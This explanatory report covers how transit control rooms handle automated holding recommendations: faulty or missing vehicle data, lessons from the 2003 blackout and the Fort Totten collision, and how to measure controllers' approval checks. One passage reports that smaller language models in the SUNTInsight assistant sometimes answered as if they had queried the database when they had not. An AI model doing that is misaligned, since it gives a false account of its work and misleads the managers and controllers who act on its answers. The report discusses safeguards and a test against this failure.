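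Airborne collision avoidance leaves slightly more time. When two aircraft come too close, onboard equipment issues an instruction to climb or descend, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point, and pilots train to respond within about five seconds. In most aircraft a pilot still flies the manoeuvre, but the air traffic controller doesn't approve it first. If the controller's instruction conflicts with the equipment's, pilots must follow the equipment's. International standards made this rule explicit after two aircraft collided over Überlingen in 2002.

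People still control such systems, but they do so beforehand. Engineers and regulators decide what should trigger the action, test the rule on many recorded or simulated cases, and investigate when the system acts wrongly. They approve a rule for thousands of future events instead of judging each one, so nobody can use local knowledge during an event. But they can take months over the decision and have it reviewed by people who would never be in the control room.

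Most dispatching decisions have minutes to spare, so an agency that finds a negative margin should first look for a step to shorten. If no step can be shortened, it can try to get the warning earlier, which means more false alerts, or choose a remedy that works later, such as holding the bus at the next control stop. It can also approve a narrow rule in advance, such as letting the system hold buses at one terminal for up to a minute. An approval step that regularly comes too late is the worst choice, because controllers check recommendations with no benefit to the service.

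## What to do when data are missing, late or wrong

Under the even-headway rule, a recommendation to hold a bus depends on the gaps to the bus in front and the bus behind, and the controller usually can't see either one. If one of them is missing from the data, or is in the data but not on the road, the software still produces a hold time that looks as precise as a correct one.

### The usual faults

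| Fault | Common causes | Effect on a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle stops reporting | Failed onboard unit, no mobile or satellite signal | Two ordinary gaps look like one long gap |
| A cancelled trip still appears | Nobody entered the cancellation, and the timetable fills the space | One long gap looks like two ordinary gaps |
| A position is stale | Late message, or a unit that resends an old position | The bus appears where it used to be |
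| A vehicle has the wrong trip | Wrong log-on, or a late bus that resembles the next trip | Its lateness can be wrong by a whole headway |
| Passenger numbers are estimates | No live counters | A full bus can count as half empty |

Many agencies publish live data in a common format called GTFS Realtime, which has separate messages for delays, vehicle positions and service alerts. *rt2gtfs*, a study of British buses, reports that the national feed it used carries only positions. Software has to match each position to a trip in the timetable to find out whether a bus is late. A cancelled trip has no position to match, so in such a feed it looks the same as a trip whose bus has a broken radio.

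*rt2gtfs* (2026) found that about half the raw records in that feed were duplicates, with the same vehicle, position and timestamp. The study attributes this to buses that stand still between downloads. But because the timestamp is the same, a duplicate doesn't confirm that the bus is still there. Software that treats every downloaded record as new would show a bus with a dead transmitter as a bus waiting at a stop. To avoid this error, software has to calculate the data's age from the timestamp inside the record.

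Even that timestamp can be wrong. *Modelling Metropolitan-area Ambulance Mobility under Blue Light Conditions* (2018) describes an onboard terminal that fetched a satellite position every 15 seconds. If a crew member pressed a status button between fetches, the terminal sent the last stored position with a new time. The error was small, but a bus at 30 kilometres an hour covers 125 metres in 15 seconds. The survey *Smart Urban Mobility* (2020) reports that positions can arrive several minutes late or not at all where the satellite signal is poor.

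*Global Geolocated Realtime Data of Interfleet Urban Transit Bus Idling* (2024) measured some of these faults in live feeds. In five Australian and New Zealand cities, an average of 5 percent of positions were more than 25 metres from the published route. The share was about 2 percent in Sydney and Christchurch and between 7 and 10 percent in Adelaide. Some of those buses were probably on a diversion or on their way to a depot, so not every case was a fault. Across the whole dataset, gaps of more than a minute without any observations made up 2.75 percent of the time, and the longest gap averaged 4 minutes 24 seconds. The gap figures seem to describe interruptions to a city's entire feed, so they would not include a single bus that stops reporting.

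Nobody seems to have published a comparable rate for cancelled trips that still appear as running, but the number of cancellations gives an idea of the risk. Suppose an agency cancels one trip in five at random, roughly the rate on Chicago's Route 81 during the pilot. If staff record 90 percent of the cancellations in time, about one hold in 50 will rely on a following bus that has been cancelled.

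Researchers can discard doubtful records. *Scalable Transit Delay Prediction at City Scale* (2026) drops trips with too few observations, timestamps that run backwards, impossible speeds or positions far from the route. A control room can run the same checks, but it still has to manage a bus whose record fails one.

### A missing bus and a cancelled bus

Bus C reaches a control stop six minutes after B. D is ten minutes behind C, and E is eight minutes behind D. The even-headway rule proposes holding C for half the difference between six and ten, which is two minutes.

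If D drops out of the feed, the next visible bus is E, 18 minutes behind C, and the rule now produces a six-minute hold for C. After that hold, C runs 12 minutes behind B and only four minutes ahead of D, which is still on the road.

In the opposite case, the garage has cancelled D but the system still shows it ten minutes away. The real gap behind C is 18 minutes, so the right hold is six minutes, but the rule gives two. The table applies the earlier waiting-time formula to the 24 minutes between B and E.

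| Situation | Hold | Real gaps afterwards (minutes) | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| D is running and visible | 2 min | 8, 8, 8 | 4 min 0 s |
| D is running but missing from the feed | 6 min | 12, 4, 8 | 4 min 40 s |
| D is cancelled and the system has the cancellation | 6 min | 12, 12 | 6 min 0 s |
| D is cancelled but still shown | 2 min | 8, 16 | 6 min 40 s |

Each error adds 40 seconds to the average wait. The missing bus also keeps C's passengers at the stop four minutes longer than necessary, and without a hold the average wait would have been 4 minutes 10 seconds. People are more likely to notice this error, because a six-minute hold is unusual and the driver may object. A two-minute hold gives them no reason to suspect that the bus behind doesn't exist.

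When a bus is missing from the data, the gap ahead of the bus behind it looks longer than it is. If B drops out of the data and A passed eight minutes before it, the gap ahead of C appears to be 14 minutes instead of six. The rule then proposes no hold, so the controller has no reason to look at C.

The error also affects the passenger estimates, which in Chicago depended partly on the gap. If two riders a minute arrive at a stop, a false gap of 14 minutes produces an estimate of 28 boardings instead of 12. The model then receives a long gap and a high passenger estimate, which are consistent with each other but come from the same error.

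### What a cap on holding catches

A three-minute cap on holds works well when D is missing from the feed. It cuts the proposed hold from six minutes to three, leaving gaps of nine, seven and eight minutes. The mean wait is then within three seconds of the best result.

When D is cancelled but still shown, the cap has no effect because the proposed two-minute hold is already below it. Once somebody enters the cancellation, the rule proposes the correct hold of six minutes, but the cap cuts it to three. Riders then wait about 22 seconds longer on average than they would with the full hold. A cap limits the damage from a hold that is too long, but it also shortens long holds that are correct.

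A limit on lateness has a similar weakness. Under Chicago's five-minute limit, a bus that is seven minutes late should not be held. But if the software wrongly matches it to the next trip, due eight minutes later, the bus appears to be a minute early, so the limit no longer applies and the software may hold it.

Comparing the visible buses with the timetable is a better test. If the timetable has a trip between C and E but the feed shows no bus there, the software should check for a cancellation. If it finds one, the 18-minute gap is real. If it doesn't, D may be running without a working transmitter, and the software can recommend holding for two minutes if D is running or six if it isn't. The controller can find out by calling D's driver or the garage.

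If a bus is still shown, the software can check whether its predicted arrival comes from a recent position or only from the timetable. This check works along the route, but at a terminal the next trip may not have started, so the lack of a moving vehicle doesn't show whether anything is wrong.

### Getting cancellations from the garage

When a driver is absent in Chicago, garage staff look for a reserve driver or somebody willing to work overtime, and cancel the trip only if they find nobody. Rodriguez and colleagues built an application that let garage staff enter the cancellation themselves. Control centre staff could see the same information, and a clerk could reverse the entry if somebody took over the trip. In the example, entering the cancellation changes the gap behind C from ten minutes to 18 and the proposed hold from two minutes to six.

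Manual entries can cause both errors in the example. If a clerk forgets to enter a cancellation, the system shows a bus that isn't coming. If she cancels a trip, finds a driver and forgets to reverse the entry, the system leaves out a bus that is running. The software can catch an unreversed cancellation by flagging any vehicle that reports on a cancelled trip. It could catch a missing cancellation by prompting the garage to confirm any trip with no driver signed on shortly before departure. Rodriguez and colleagues do not report how many cancellations clerks entered late or missed.

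The application also recorded supervisors' changes to departures. Supervisors had usually written these on paper at the terminal, so a controller who saw a bus leave early had to ask whether someone had sent it early on purpose. Without the application's record, software could treat a deliberate correction as a new problem and try to undo it.

### Safeguards in order

The mildest safeguard is to show the age of the data next to the recommendation. This should be the age of the oldest position used in the calculation, since a recent position for C does not show where D is. If D has been stuck in traffic since its last report, the forecast gap can be wrong by the full age of the data, and the hold by half of that. If the position is 4 minutes 24 seconds old, the hold can be wrong by up to 2 minutes 12 seconds, which is more than the correct hold in the example.

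The display should also mark estimated values. A supervisor at the stop could mistake "40 aboard" for a count, but would be more likely to look through the windows and check if the display read "about 40 aboard, average for this hour." An arrival time that comes only from the timetable needs a similar mark.

The software should withhold a recommendation if the data fall below a minimum quality. The specification has to define that minimum in terms an auditor can check. For a hold, it could require positions less than two minutes old for all three buses, a plausible match between each bus and its trip, and an explanation for every timetabled trip between them. A single score, such as "data quality 80 percent", would not show which condition had failed.

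Stricter conditions make the software withhold more recommendations. If each position has a 5 percent chance of failing a check and a recommendation needs three positions, the software will withhold about 14 percent of recommendations. This assumes that failures are independent, but they probably cluster where tall buildings or tunnels block the signal. Controllers could then repeatedly lose recommendations at the same few stops even if the network average looked acceptable.

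The software can switch to a fallback rule before it stops making recommendations. The right rule depends on which data are unreliable. The holds below are for bus C on the route with a planned headway of eight minutes.

| Unreliable data | What the software can still use | Hold for C |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger estimates | The even-headway rule | 2 min |
| The arrival time of D | The planned headway minus the gap in front | 8 − 6 = 2 min |
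| The gaps in front and behind | C's own timetable | Until its scheduled departure |
| The position of C | Nothing | No recommendation |

The Chicago fallback covers only the first row. The rule in the second row would have prevented the six-minute hold when D dropped out of the feed. But if D is cancelled and the system still shows it as running with apparently good data, nothing would trigger the software to switch to that rule. Even if it did switch, the rule would again give two minutes. Staff can also have their own fallback. Before the pilot, supervisors on Route 81 told operators of the trips after a missing one to leave early, which Rodriguez and colleagues describe as a simplified version of the even-headway strategy.

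The software must show the controller when it has switched to a simple rule, for example with "Simple rule since 8:14, no position for bus D". Otherwise she may assume that a proposed hold accounts for passenger numbers when it doesn't. The log should also record the method, so that an auditor can compare how often staff accept each method's proposals. It helps to wait until the data have been good for a few minutes before switching back, or the method may change with every new position.

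### How two control rooms lost sight of the grid

A screen without alerts can mean that service is running normally or that the alert software has stopped. The two conditions looked the same in an Ohio control room on 14 August 2003, a few hours before a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. *August 14th Blackout*, the official investigation by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, describes two separate failures that afternoon.

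The first was at MISO, the organisation that monitored the reliability of the grid across much of the Midwest. Its state estimator, a program that combines measurements with a model of the grid, normally calculated the grid's condition every five minutes. A second program used the result to test what would happen if another line or power plant failed. At about 12:15, the state estimator's result stopped matching the measurements because a line had gone out of service and nobody had set up the link that would have automatically updated the model.

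An analyst corrected the line's status and had a good result by 13:00. While troubleshooting, he had turned off the trigger that ran the program every five minutes, and he forgot to turn it back on before going to lunch. Staff noticed at about 14:40, but when they restarted the automatic runs, the program failed again. A different line, which belonged to a neighbouring area, had failed at 14:02 after touching a tree, and its status had no automatic link to MISO's model either.

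At 15:09, an engineer suggested that this line was the cause, but a member of the control-room staff mistakenly told him it was in service. He kept trying to make the model work on that basis until about 15:29, when a call to the neighbouring organisation confirmed that the line was out of service. The state estimator and the program that tested failures were fully automatic again at 16:04.

The second failure was at FirstEnergy, the utility that supplied the Cleveland and Akron area. Shortly after 14:14, its control room's alarm and logging software stopped working, and it did not recover until after the blackout. When a major transmission line failed at 15:05, FirstEnergy's staff did not know, and they did not test what the loss of another would do. The Task Force later simulated more than 800 possible failures and found that the grid could have survived any one of them before 15:05. After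 the line was lost, two of them would have immediately overloaded several other lines.

Either a working model at MISO or working alarms at FirstEnergy could alone have revealed the danger. FirstEnergy's staff did not know that anything was wrong, so they failed to warn neighbouring utilities, as the blog Knowledge Problem points out. By about 15:46, both organisations had begun to realise that the grid was in jeopardy. At that point, only cutting at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout, but nobody did so. The loss of another major line at 16:06 set off the uncontrolled cascade.

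MISO's state estimator correctly flagged its first result as outside the acceptable error. But withholding a bad result does not protect anyone if there is no fallback and staff don't know how old the last good result is. A line on the screen reading "last valid result 13:00" would have shown at 14:40 that the assessment was 100 minutes old.

The line that caused the second failure had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's area, but its wrong status stopped the calculation for MISO's whole region. A transit agency can avoid this weakness by checking data separately for each recommendation, so that a broken transmitter on one bus doesn't stop recommendations for other routes.

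*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, the North American grid's reliability organisation, required FirstEnergy to fix its alarm software and write a procedure for notifying control-room staff when a critical function was lost. It also required MISO to arrange for timely information about failed lines in neighbouring systems and provide a backup for every function critical to reliability.

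### A regular test signal

A regular test signal shows controllers whether the system is still working when there are no alerts. Once a minute, for example, a program can add an imaginary bus with a known problem to the incoming data. The software should detect the problem and send an alert to the controller's screen, which labels it as a test and shows the time it arrived. If two tests in a row fail to arrive, a separate device warns the controller. That device needs its own power supply and clock, or the fault that stops the alerts may stop the warning too.

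The test has to cover every step from the incoming data to the screen. In FirstEnergy's control room, a clock that runs on the screen itself would have kept running after the alarm software failed. With a complete test every five minutes, staff could have noticed the failure by about 14:20, some 45 minutes before they lost the first major line.

Controllers shouldn't have to acknowledge each test, because that would add another interruption every minute. A small line of text is enough, as long as it distinguishes "checked at 8:14, no problems found" from "too few data to check" and "not running". The display for each bus should also distinguish a hold of zero, which means the gaps are even, from a blank, which means the software couldn't calculate a hold.

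### The train that disappeared near Fort Totten

A test signal can show that software is running even when the software is receiving false data. On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station, killing the moving train's driver and eight other people. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), explains how the train control system failed to detect the stopped train.

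The system located trains with track circuits. Equipment at one end of each section of track sends an electrical signal through the rails to a receiver at the other end. A train's wheels divert the signal, and the system then treats the section as occupied. Many faults, such as a broken wire, also stop the signal, so they make the system stop trains unnecessarily instead of letting them collide. Near Fort Totten, however, the electronics produced stray pulses that reached the receiver through the equipment racks. These pulses resembled the real signal closely enough that the system treated the section as empty even when a train was on it.

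Crews had replaced part of the circuit on 16 and 17 June and increased its transmitter power. From then until the collision five days later, the circuit missed almost every train. An undetected train received no speed command, so it braked, but most trains apparently had enough speed to roll into the next section, where the system detected them again. On 22 June, train 214, slowed by a train ahead, entered the faulty section at about 40 kilometres an hour and stopped with its whole length inside it.

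The system had already stopped train 112 behind train 214. When the track ahead appeared clear, the system commanded train 112 to travel at 55 miles an hour (89 km/h). The trains collided about 48 seconds later. A curve and a fence had hidden train 214 from train 112's driver, who applied the emergency brake too late.

Staff in the control centre had been receiving about 8,000 track circuit alarms a week, an average of 48 an hour across the network. About 5,000 were for circuits that showed a train where there was none, and about 3,000 were for circuits that failed to show a train. The agency had classed these alarms as minor, so if nobody acknowledged one within 60 seconds, their software acknowledged and deleted it.

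The software also deleted a train from the screen, without an alarm, if every sign of it disappeared for 30 seconds. The agency used this rule because faulty circuits created more than 1,000 "ghost" trains a week, which would otherwise have cluttered the display. But the software could not distinguish a ghost from a real train that the circuits had stopped detecting.

The NTSB concluded that the controllers could not have been expected to know about the coming collision or to warn either driver. The number of alarms would have desensitised them, and the transit agency had not designed their displays to warn of collisions. More attentive staff would not, therefore, have been a reliable remedy.

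Counting the alarms by device would have been more useful than showing them one at a time. About 100 of the network's roughly 3,000 circuits produced most of them. A circuit that began to miss nearly every train right after maintenance should stand out in a daily count, even if each alarm clears after a minute. After the collision, the NTSB urged the agency to analyse track data in real time and generate automatic alerts when a train disappeared from the data. A bus agency can make the same count for vehicles that drop out of its feed, and will probably find that a few faulty units cause many of the dropouts.

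NTSB concluded that the agency would have found the fault if, after the work in June, it had used a more thorough test that it had developed following two near-collisions in 2005. None of the technicians NTSB interviewed knew about that test. When investigators placed a metal connection across the rails to imitate a train's wheels, the circuit detected it at the transmitter end, missed it in the middle and detected it only some of the time at the receiver end. A test at the transmitter end alone would therefore have found nothing wrong.

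Test signals for a bus system should cover several kinds of failure. A simulated late bus shows only that the software can detect lateness. Other tests should include a bus that disappears between two stops, one that keeps sending the same position and one that reports on a cancelled trip. When a real bus disappears, the screen should keep it at its last known position, marked as lost, until it reports again or somebody accounts for it. Some buses will then appear where they no longer are, but the controller can see that they need checking.

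### Answers without a database query

Most missing data leave some trace, such as an old timestamp or an empty space on the map, but a large language model can write a fluent answer without retrieving any data and give no sign of it. *An agentic system for LLM-driven public transportation analytics* (Liu, Rios and colleagues, 2026) presents SUNTInsight, an assistant for transit managers in Salvador, Brazil. A manager types a question in ordinary language, the model writes a database query, and the system retrieves the data for the model to interpret.

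PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Turns Transit Data Into More Targeted Decisions* (2026) reports that, during development, some smaller models had trouble using the database and sometimes answered as though they had queried it when they had not. Larger models built for reasoning performed more consistently. The article gives no failure rates, so it is unclear how much better the larger models were or whether they sometimes did the same thing.

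SUNTInsight analyses recorded demand and doesn't propose live holds, but its answers can still influence the service. For one bus line between 7 and 8 a.m., it retrieved 428 records from 103 stops and found crowding concentrated in certain neighbourhoods. This supported short-turns and headway control on the busy sections instead of extra buses along the whole line. A model that had retrieved no records could have written an equally plausible answer that named the wrong neighbourhoods.

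The developers made the system display the query and its results with the answer, and log prompts, queries, outputs and errors. They also restricted what the generated queries could do to the database. A manager may have time to check the answer by reading the query, but a controller with two minutes to decide on a hold doesn't, so ordinary software should do the checking for her. It can print the number of records and the time of the newest one directly from the database, and block any answer containing live figures if the log shows no successful query. It should also block such an answer if the result is empty, because a query for the wrong line may run without an error and return nothing.

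An agency can test for this fault before buying such an assistant. It disconnects the database, asks the questions controllers normally ask, and counts any answer that gives a current position, delay or passenger number as a failure.

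## Making approval a real check

An approval gate improves the service only if the controller accepts good recommendations and stops bad ones. She can mistakenly approve a two-minute hold for bus C that depends on a cancelled bus behind it, or reject a correct hold because she would have handled the delay differently. Measures against one error often make the other more common. Telling controllers to be more suspicious, for example, will probably make them reject more good recommendations as well as more bad ones.

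### Accepting wrong recommendations

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other available information shows it is wrong. Complacency, a related lapse, is checking a system too rarely because it usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on both and finds that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it.

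A controller may check every recommended hold carefully in a quiet hour but approve similar ones without reading them while she is on the phone about an accident.

Controllers also get little reward for checking. Suppose 4 of 200 recommendations are wrong and a proper check takes 45 seconds. Checking all 200 takes two and a half hours, or about 37 minutes for each error found. A controller could easily check the first 40, find nothing wrong and conclude that she is wasting her time.

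Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which transit controllers check recommendations that include known errors. The closest recent evidence is from the Swedish ambulance trial, where the mark on the screen raised the share of cases in which dispatchers chose the model's patient by 27 percentage points, but the share of correct choices by only six. Many of the changed decisions were therefore not improvements. If the mark never led dispatchers to switch away from the model's patient, it changed at most ten or eleven decisions per hundred from right to wrong. The real number may be much lower, because when three or more patients are waiting, a dispatcher can switch from one wrong choice to another.

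Software could mark the recommendations most likely to be wrong, such as those based on old positions. If it marked 50 of the 200 and those included three of the four errors, checking those 50 would take about 12 minutes per error. But the Swedish dispatchers followed the model almost as often when its mark signalled low confidence, so a coloured label may not be enough. The software could instead require the controller to open the underlying data before accepting a marked recommendation.

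### Rejecting good recommendations

The dispatchers in the Copenhagen trial made the opposite error and left many correct alerts unused. Transit controllers have similar doubts. Kopp, Weitemeyer and colleagues talked to controllers and managers at several transit companies while building a prototype that recommended short-turns (*Künstliche Intelligenz zur Entscheidungsunterstützung in Leitstellen des Personennahverkehrs*, 2023). Controllers told them that good decisions need a certain gut feeling that no software can measure or include in its calculations. Kopp and colleagues suspect that some controllers also feared being replaced and wanted to keep their knowledge to themselves.

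It was reasonable to distrust this prototype. One version made more than 50 wrong suggestions for every short-turn it identified correctly, and it still missed two or three short-turns. Another made fewer than one wrong suggestion for each correct one but missed more than 30 short-turns. The team never put the model into service.

However, "wrong" meant that controllers had not ordered a short-turn at the time. The records could not show whether they had decided against one or had been too busy with a more serious incident, so some of the 50 may have been good advice.

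Software that learns from past decisions also learns the hasty ones. If it copies a mistake that many controllers make, requiring their approval gives little protection, because they will tend to approve a recommendation that matches what they would have done.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

A series of air traffic experiments tested how much people's preference for their own method affects which recommendations they accept. In the first, 16 professional controllers had to keep simulated aircraft on conflicting paths a safe distance apart (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013, *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*).

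*Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes the method. Each controller first solved conflicts without advice, unknowingly meeting the same conflict four times. Later the controller faced that conflict again with a recommendation that appeared to come from a machine but was actually a replay of either the controller's own solution or a colleague's different but safe one.

In TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, controllers accepted their own solutions more often than their colleagues', agreed with them more and responded to them faster. But they still rejected 61 of the 256 replays of their own solutions (23.8 percent).

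In 2015, Westin, Borst and Hilburn looked for the reason in a study of 14 Swedish controllers, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. They considered whether controllers were biased against machines, whether the display hid the logic of the advice, and whether controllers solved the same conflict differently on different days.

To test for bias, researchers told five experienced controllers that some recommendations came from a human controller and others from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of 20, so there was almost no difference in acceptance to measure. In questionnaires, they rated the "human" advice as slightly safer and more like their own, although the solutions were the same. In a test with nine trainees, the display made no difference to how much advice they accepted. The trainees accepted 14 of 18 recommendations based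 on their own solutions and 12 of 18 based on a colleague's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Inconsistency is the most promising explanation. All 14 controllers solved the repeated conflict the same way at least three times out of four, but only under a broad definition of "the same way". Seven always steered their chosen aircraft behind the other one, and four always steered it in front. Only six always chose the same aircraft. A controller could therefore recognise her general approach in a recommendation and still dislike the details. The first experiment may also have replayed a detail that did not matter to the controller and changed one that did.

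An agency should therefore not read its rejection rate as an error rate. In the first experiment, every recommendation was safe and many were solutions the controllers had devised themselves, yet they rejected 24 percent of their own solutions. The rate does not measure distrust of machines either, because people's choices vary even when no machine is involved. The 24 percent figure does not transfer to bus holds, which leave less room for personal style than steering aircraft does.

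Low rejection rates are not reassuring either. Two participants in the experienced group reported accepting advice they disagreed with, although their ratings of individual recommendations were generally high. The researchers had told everyone that the advice would always solve the conflict, so accepting all of it was a sensible way to save effort. Controllers at a transit agency may also accept everything if managers introduce the software as reliable.

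### Why the approval rate says little

Suppose again that 4 of 200 recommendations are wrong. Two controllers each see all 200 and reject 10, so both have an approval rate of 95 percent. The first controller picks her 10 at random. Each wrong recommendation has a 5 percent chance of being among them, so she catches 0.2 of the four on average and catches none about four times in five. The second controller checks the data before deciding and catches all four.

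The table adds a controller who approves everything and one who rejects whatever seems doubtful.

| Controller | Approval rate | Wrong ones caught | Good ones rejected | Rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects 10 at random | 95% | 0.2 | 9.8 | 2% |
| Checks and rejects 10 | 95% | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 | 0 | – |
| Rejects 40 doubtful ones | 80% | 4 | 36 | 10% |

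An auditor needs the catch rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations a controller stops, and the needless rejection rate, which is the share of good ones she turns down. The controller who rejects at random has a rate of 5 percent on both, while the one who checks has a catch rate of 100 percent and a needless rejection rate of 3 percent. If the two rates are equal, the controller is not telling good recommendations from bad ones, and the approval step only discards some of the software's recommendations.

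If approving a wrong recommendation does much more harm than rejecting a good one, the controller who rejects 40 recommendations is a better safeguard than the one who approves them all. A manager who sees only approval rates might retrain the first controller and praise the second. A target for rejections would be no more useful than approval rates, because controllers could meet it by rejecting recommendations at random.

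Four errors are also too few to judge an individual controller, because one who stops only half of wrong recommendations still has a one in 16 chance of catching all four.

### What a person needs to catch an error

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists conditions for effective human oversight. The person overseeing the AI must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They must then be able and willing to act, and a workable action must exist.

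Suppose the system recommends holding bus C for two minutes on the assumption that bus D is running behind it, but D has been cancelled. The controller can stop this error only if five conditions hold: the cancellation appears somewhere she can look, she looks there, she understands that it changes the gap behind C, she has the authority to change the hold, and she has time to reach the driver. If each condition holds 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, she stops only about 59 percent of such errors. Training her to interpret gaps better would help little if the garage never enters the cancellation.

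Controllers' willingness to check recommendations depends partly on their employer. Gaube and colleagues warn against productivity targets that reward accepting recommendations quickly over evaluating them critically. An agency that measures controllers by how fast they clear recommendations discourages them from checking.

### What to show on the screen

For most design choices, the evidence from control rooms is indirect, so an agency should test them with its own staff.

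Many designers try to improve the check by explaining the recommendation. Trainees in the 2015 experiment used two displays, one showing the safe headings at the aircraft's current speed and the other showing the safe combinations of heading and speed at a glance. They found the logic of the advice much easier to understand on the fuller display, though they also found it more cluttered. The choice of display did not change how much of the advice they accepted. Westin and colleagues note that the display showed the traffic around the aircraft but not why the software preferred one solution to another. Because all the advice was safe, the experiment could not show whether a better display helps people catch errors.

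The short-turn prototype explained its recommendations by listing the factors that had most influenced the model, such as the vehicle's delay and its distance from the end of the line. Controllers showed little interest and said they had no time to read explanations during an incident. Kopp and colleagues think some may also have felt that the explanations devalued their intuition by implying that a formula could replace it.

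A good explanation can hide an error. "Hold C because the gap behind it is ten minutes" sounds equally convincing whether or not bus D is running. Marking arrival times that come only from the timetable is more useful here than the explanation, because the controller then knows what to check with the garage.

A recommendation should show the forecast for what happens if nobody acts next to the action's downside, which for C is a two-minute delay for everyone aboard. If the hold improved the forecast by only a few seconds, the controller could reject the proposal at once.

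But both forecasts come from the same model, so comparing them will not expose a mistake in it. Displaying a large loss beside the accept button also pressures the dispatcher to accept. Showing the probability of the loss would make the comparison fairer.

**Alternatives.** When the screen shows several options, as in the power-grid tool GridOptions, the operator chooses among them instead of accepting or rejecting a single proposal. Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that this reduces both excessive trust and excessive distrust, but they give no figures. The air traffic results offer some support. Each experienced controller was consistent, but they disagreed on whether to steer an aircraft in front of the other or behind it, so a single recommendation will conflict with somebody's usual method.

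Three options take longer to read than one, which matters when the controller has only a minute to decide. If all three are based on the same false gap, choosing among them doesn't check whether the gap is real, and she may assume that one of them must be right. The list should always include taking no action.

### What to ask of the controller

A controller who has to record her own judgement before she sees the software's proposal cannot simply copy it. She might choose "no hold", "short hold" or "long hold" for C before seeing that the software proposes a two-minute hold. Reviewers could then see from the log when the proposal changed her mind, and check whether the change was an improvement.

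This method takes time. In the earlier telephone timeline, the train dispatcher had 135 seconds to accept, and another 45-second decision would use a third of that. The method could also lead controllers to reject more good advice. Controllers in the 2013 experiment were more willing to accept recommendations that matched their own solutions, and someone who has just committed to an answer has more reason to defend it. The method is suitable for training, or for a random 10% of cases where there is time to spare.

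**Edits.** If the system proposes holding C for two minutes and a controller would hold it for one, a screen with only "accept" and "reject" forces her to approve a hold she considers too long or discard a proposal she mostly agrees with. If she can change the time, the system records a one-minute difference, and the developers learn much more from that than from a rejection. The consistency results suggest that many disagreements are small differences like this one.

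The software has not calculated the effects of an edited action, though. A train dispatcher who swaps two trains may create a new conflict further along the line, so the software has to recalculate and show her the result before she confirms. Edits are also weak evidence of checking, because a dispatcher can shorten a hold by 30 seconds without asking whether D was running.

Asking controllers why they rejected a recommendation can show whether they objected to the data or to the action. But if only rejection requires an extra step, accepting becomes the easier choice, especially for a busy controller. Kopp and colleagues found that control centres are already late in documenting what controllers learn by radio and telephone, and sometimes document it incompletely, because urgent measures come first. The notes can also contain personal details about people in an accident, which makes them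 harder to analyse.

Controllers who reject a recommendation could give their reason with one tap on a short list, and they should be able to wait until the incident is over to do it. Also asking for a reason after a random sample of acceptances would reduce the difference in effort between rejecting and accepting.

Sending dispatchers fewer recommendations per hour gives them time to check each one. If a check takes 45 seconds, 20 recommendations take 15 minutes of every hour, and 60 take 45 minutes. Nobody who also answers emergency calls can check 60 properly. Leaving out the weakest recommendations also reduces the false alarms that teach people to ignore a system.

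A fixed limit on recommendations has the most effect during a major disruption, when more of them are worth reading. The software then has to rank them, and the controller cannot object to a bad ranking if she never sees what it left out. The log should keep the suppressed recommendations so that reviewers can sample them. Alternatively, the software could hold back minor recommendations only while the controller is on an emergency call, and let them expire if the call lasts too long.

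### More answers than yes and no

Gaube and colleagues apply their framework to air traffic control and list six responses to a recommendation. Their example illustrates a planning template and is not evidence that controllers use all six, but the list works well as a checklist. The last column applies the list to the hold for bus C.

| Response | In air traffic control | On a bus route |
|---|---|---|
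| Accept | Use the recommendation as it is | Hold C for two minutes |
| Change | Adjust part of the solution | Hold C for one minute |
| Override | Use the controller's own judgement | Let C run and short-turn B |
| Seek verification | Ask pilots, supervisors or ground staff | Ask the garage whether D is running |
| Disable | Switch off a function for some situations and work manually | Stop hold proposals on a route with a diversion |
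| Escalate | Call technical support or log the case for later study | Report that the screen shows a cancelled bus |

A screen that offers only "accept" and "reject" records the other four badly or not at all. A controller who wants to ask the garage about D may let the proposal expire, and the log will then show a late answer even though she was checking carefully. A "checking" button would record what she is doing. It cannot pause the deadline, because C keeps moving, so the screen should still show the time left.

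Disabling a function needs more care than the other responses because it affects later cases. In the 2003 blackout, the analyst who had turned off the automatic trigger forgot to turn it back on. A control room can avoid this by having disabled functions turn back on at a set time unless someone extends the shutdown, and by showing on every screen which functions are off.

Escalation also lets an agency connect errors that look minor on their own. In the air traffic example, experienced controllers collect reports from different sectors to find problems that several people have run into. One rejected hold at a stop may only reflect a controller's preference, but if five controllers report impossible gaps at that stop, the position data there are probably faulty.

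Some approval gates add a second person, as Deutsche Bahn plans to do with the train dispatcher and the signal setter. If each catches 70 percent of errors and they check independently, together they catch 91 percent. But if each relies on the other and catches only 40 percent, together they catch 64 percent, fewer than one careful person would. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to hiring, they found this risk of relying on each other between two people with formal oversight duties. Giving each person different things to check reduces the risk. For example, the dispatcher could be responsible for the order of the trains and the signal setter for the local track.

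### How to measure the check

Experienced controllers from another shift can review a sample of past recommendations. They should see what the original controller could see at the time, but not her decision or the outcome, because both would influence their judgement. To trace an error, they also need the inputs behind the recommendation. For air traffic systems, Gaube and colleagues suggest logging details such as the wind estimates used to predict a flight path. The equivalents for a bus hold are the gaps to the buses ahead and behind, the age of each bus's position data, and the passenger estimates.

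Reviewing all 10 rejections is quick, but reviewing approvals takes far more work. The controller who rejects at random lets through almost four errors among her 190 approvals, so a random sample of 50 would contain about one. The agency has to review hundreds of approvals or pick more of the suspicious ones, such as those based on old data, and correct its statistics for that choice.

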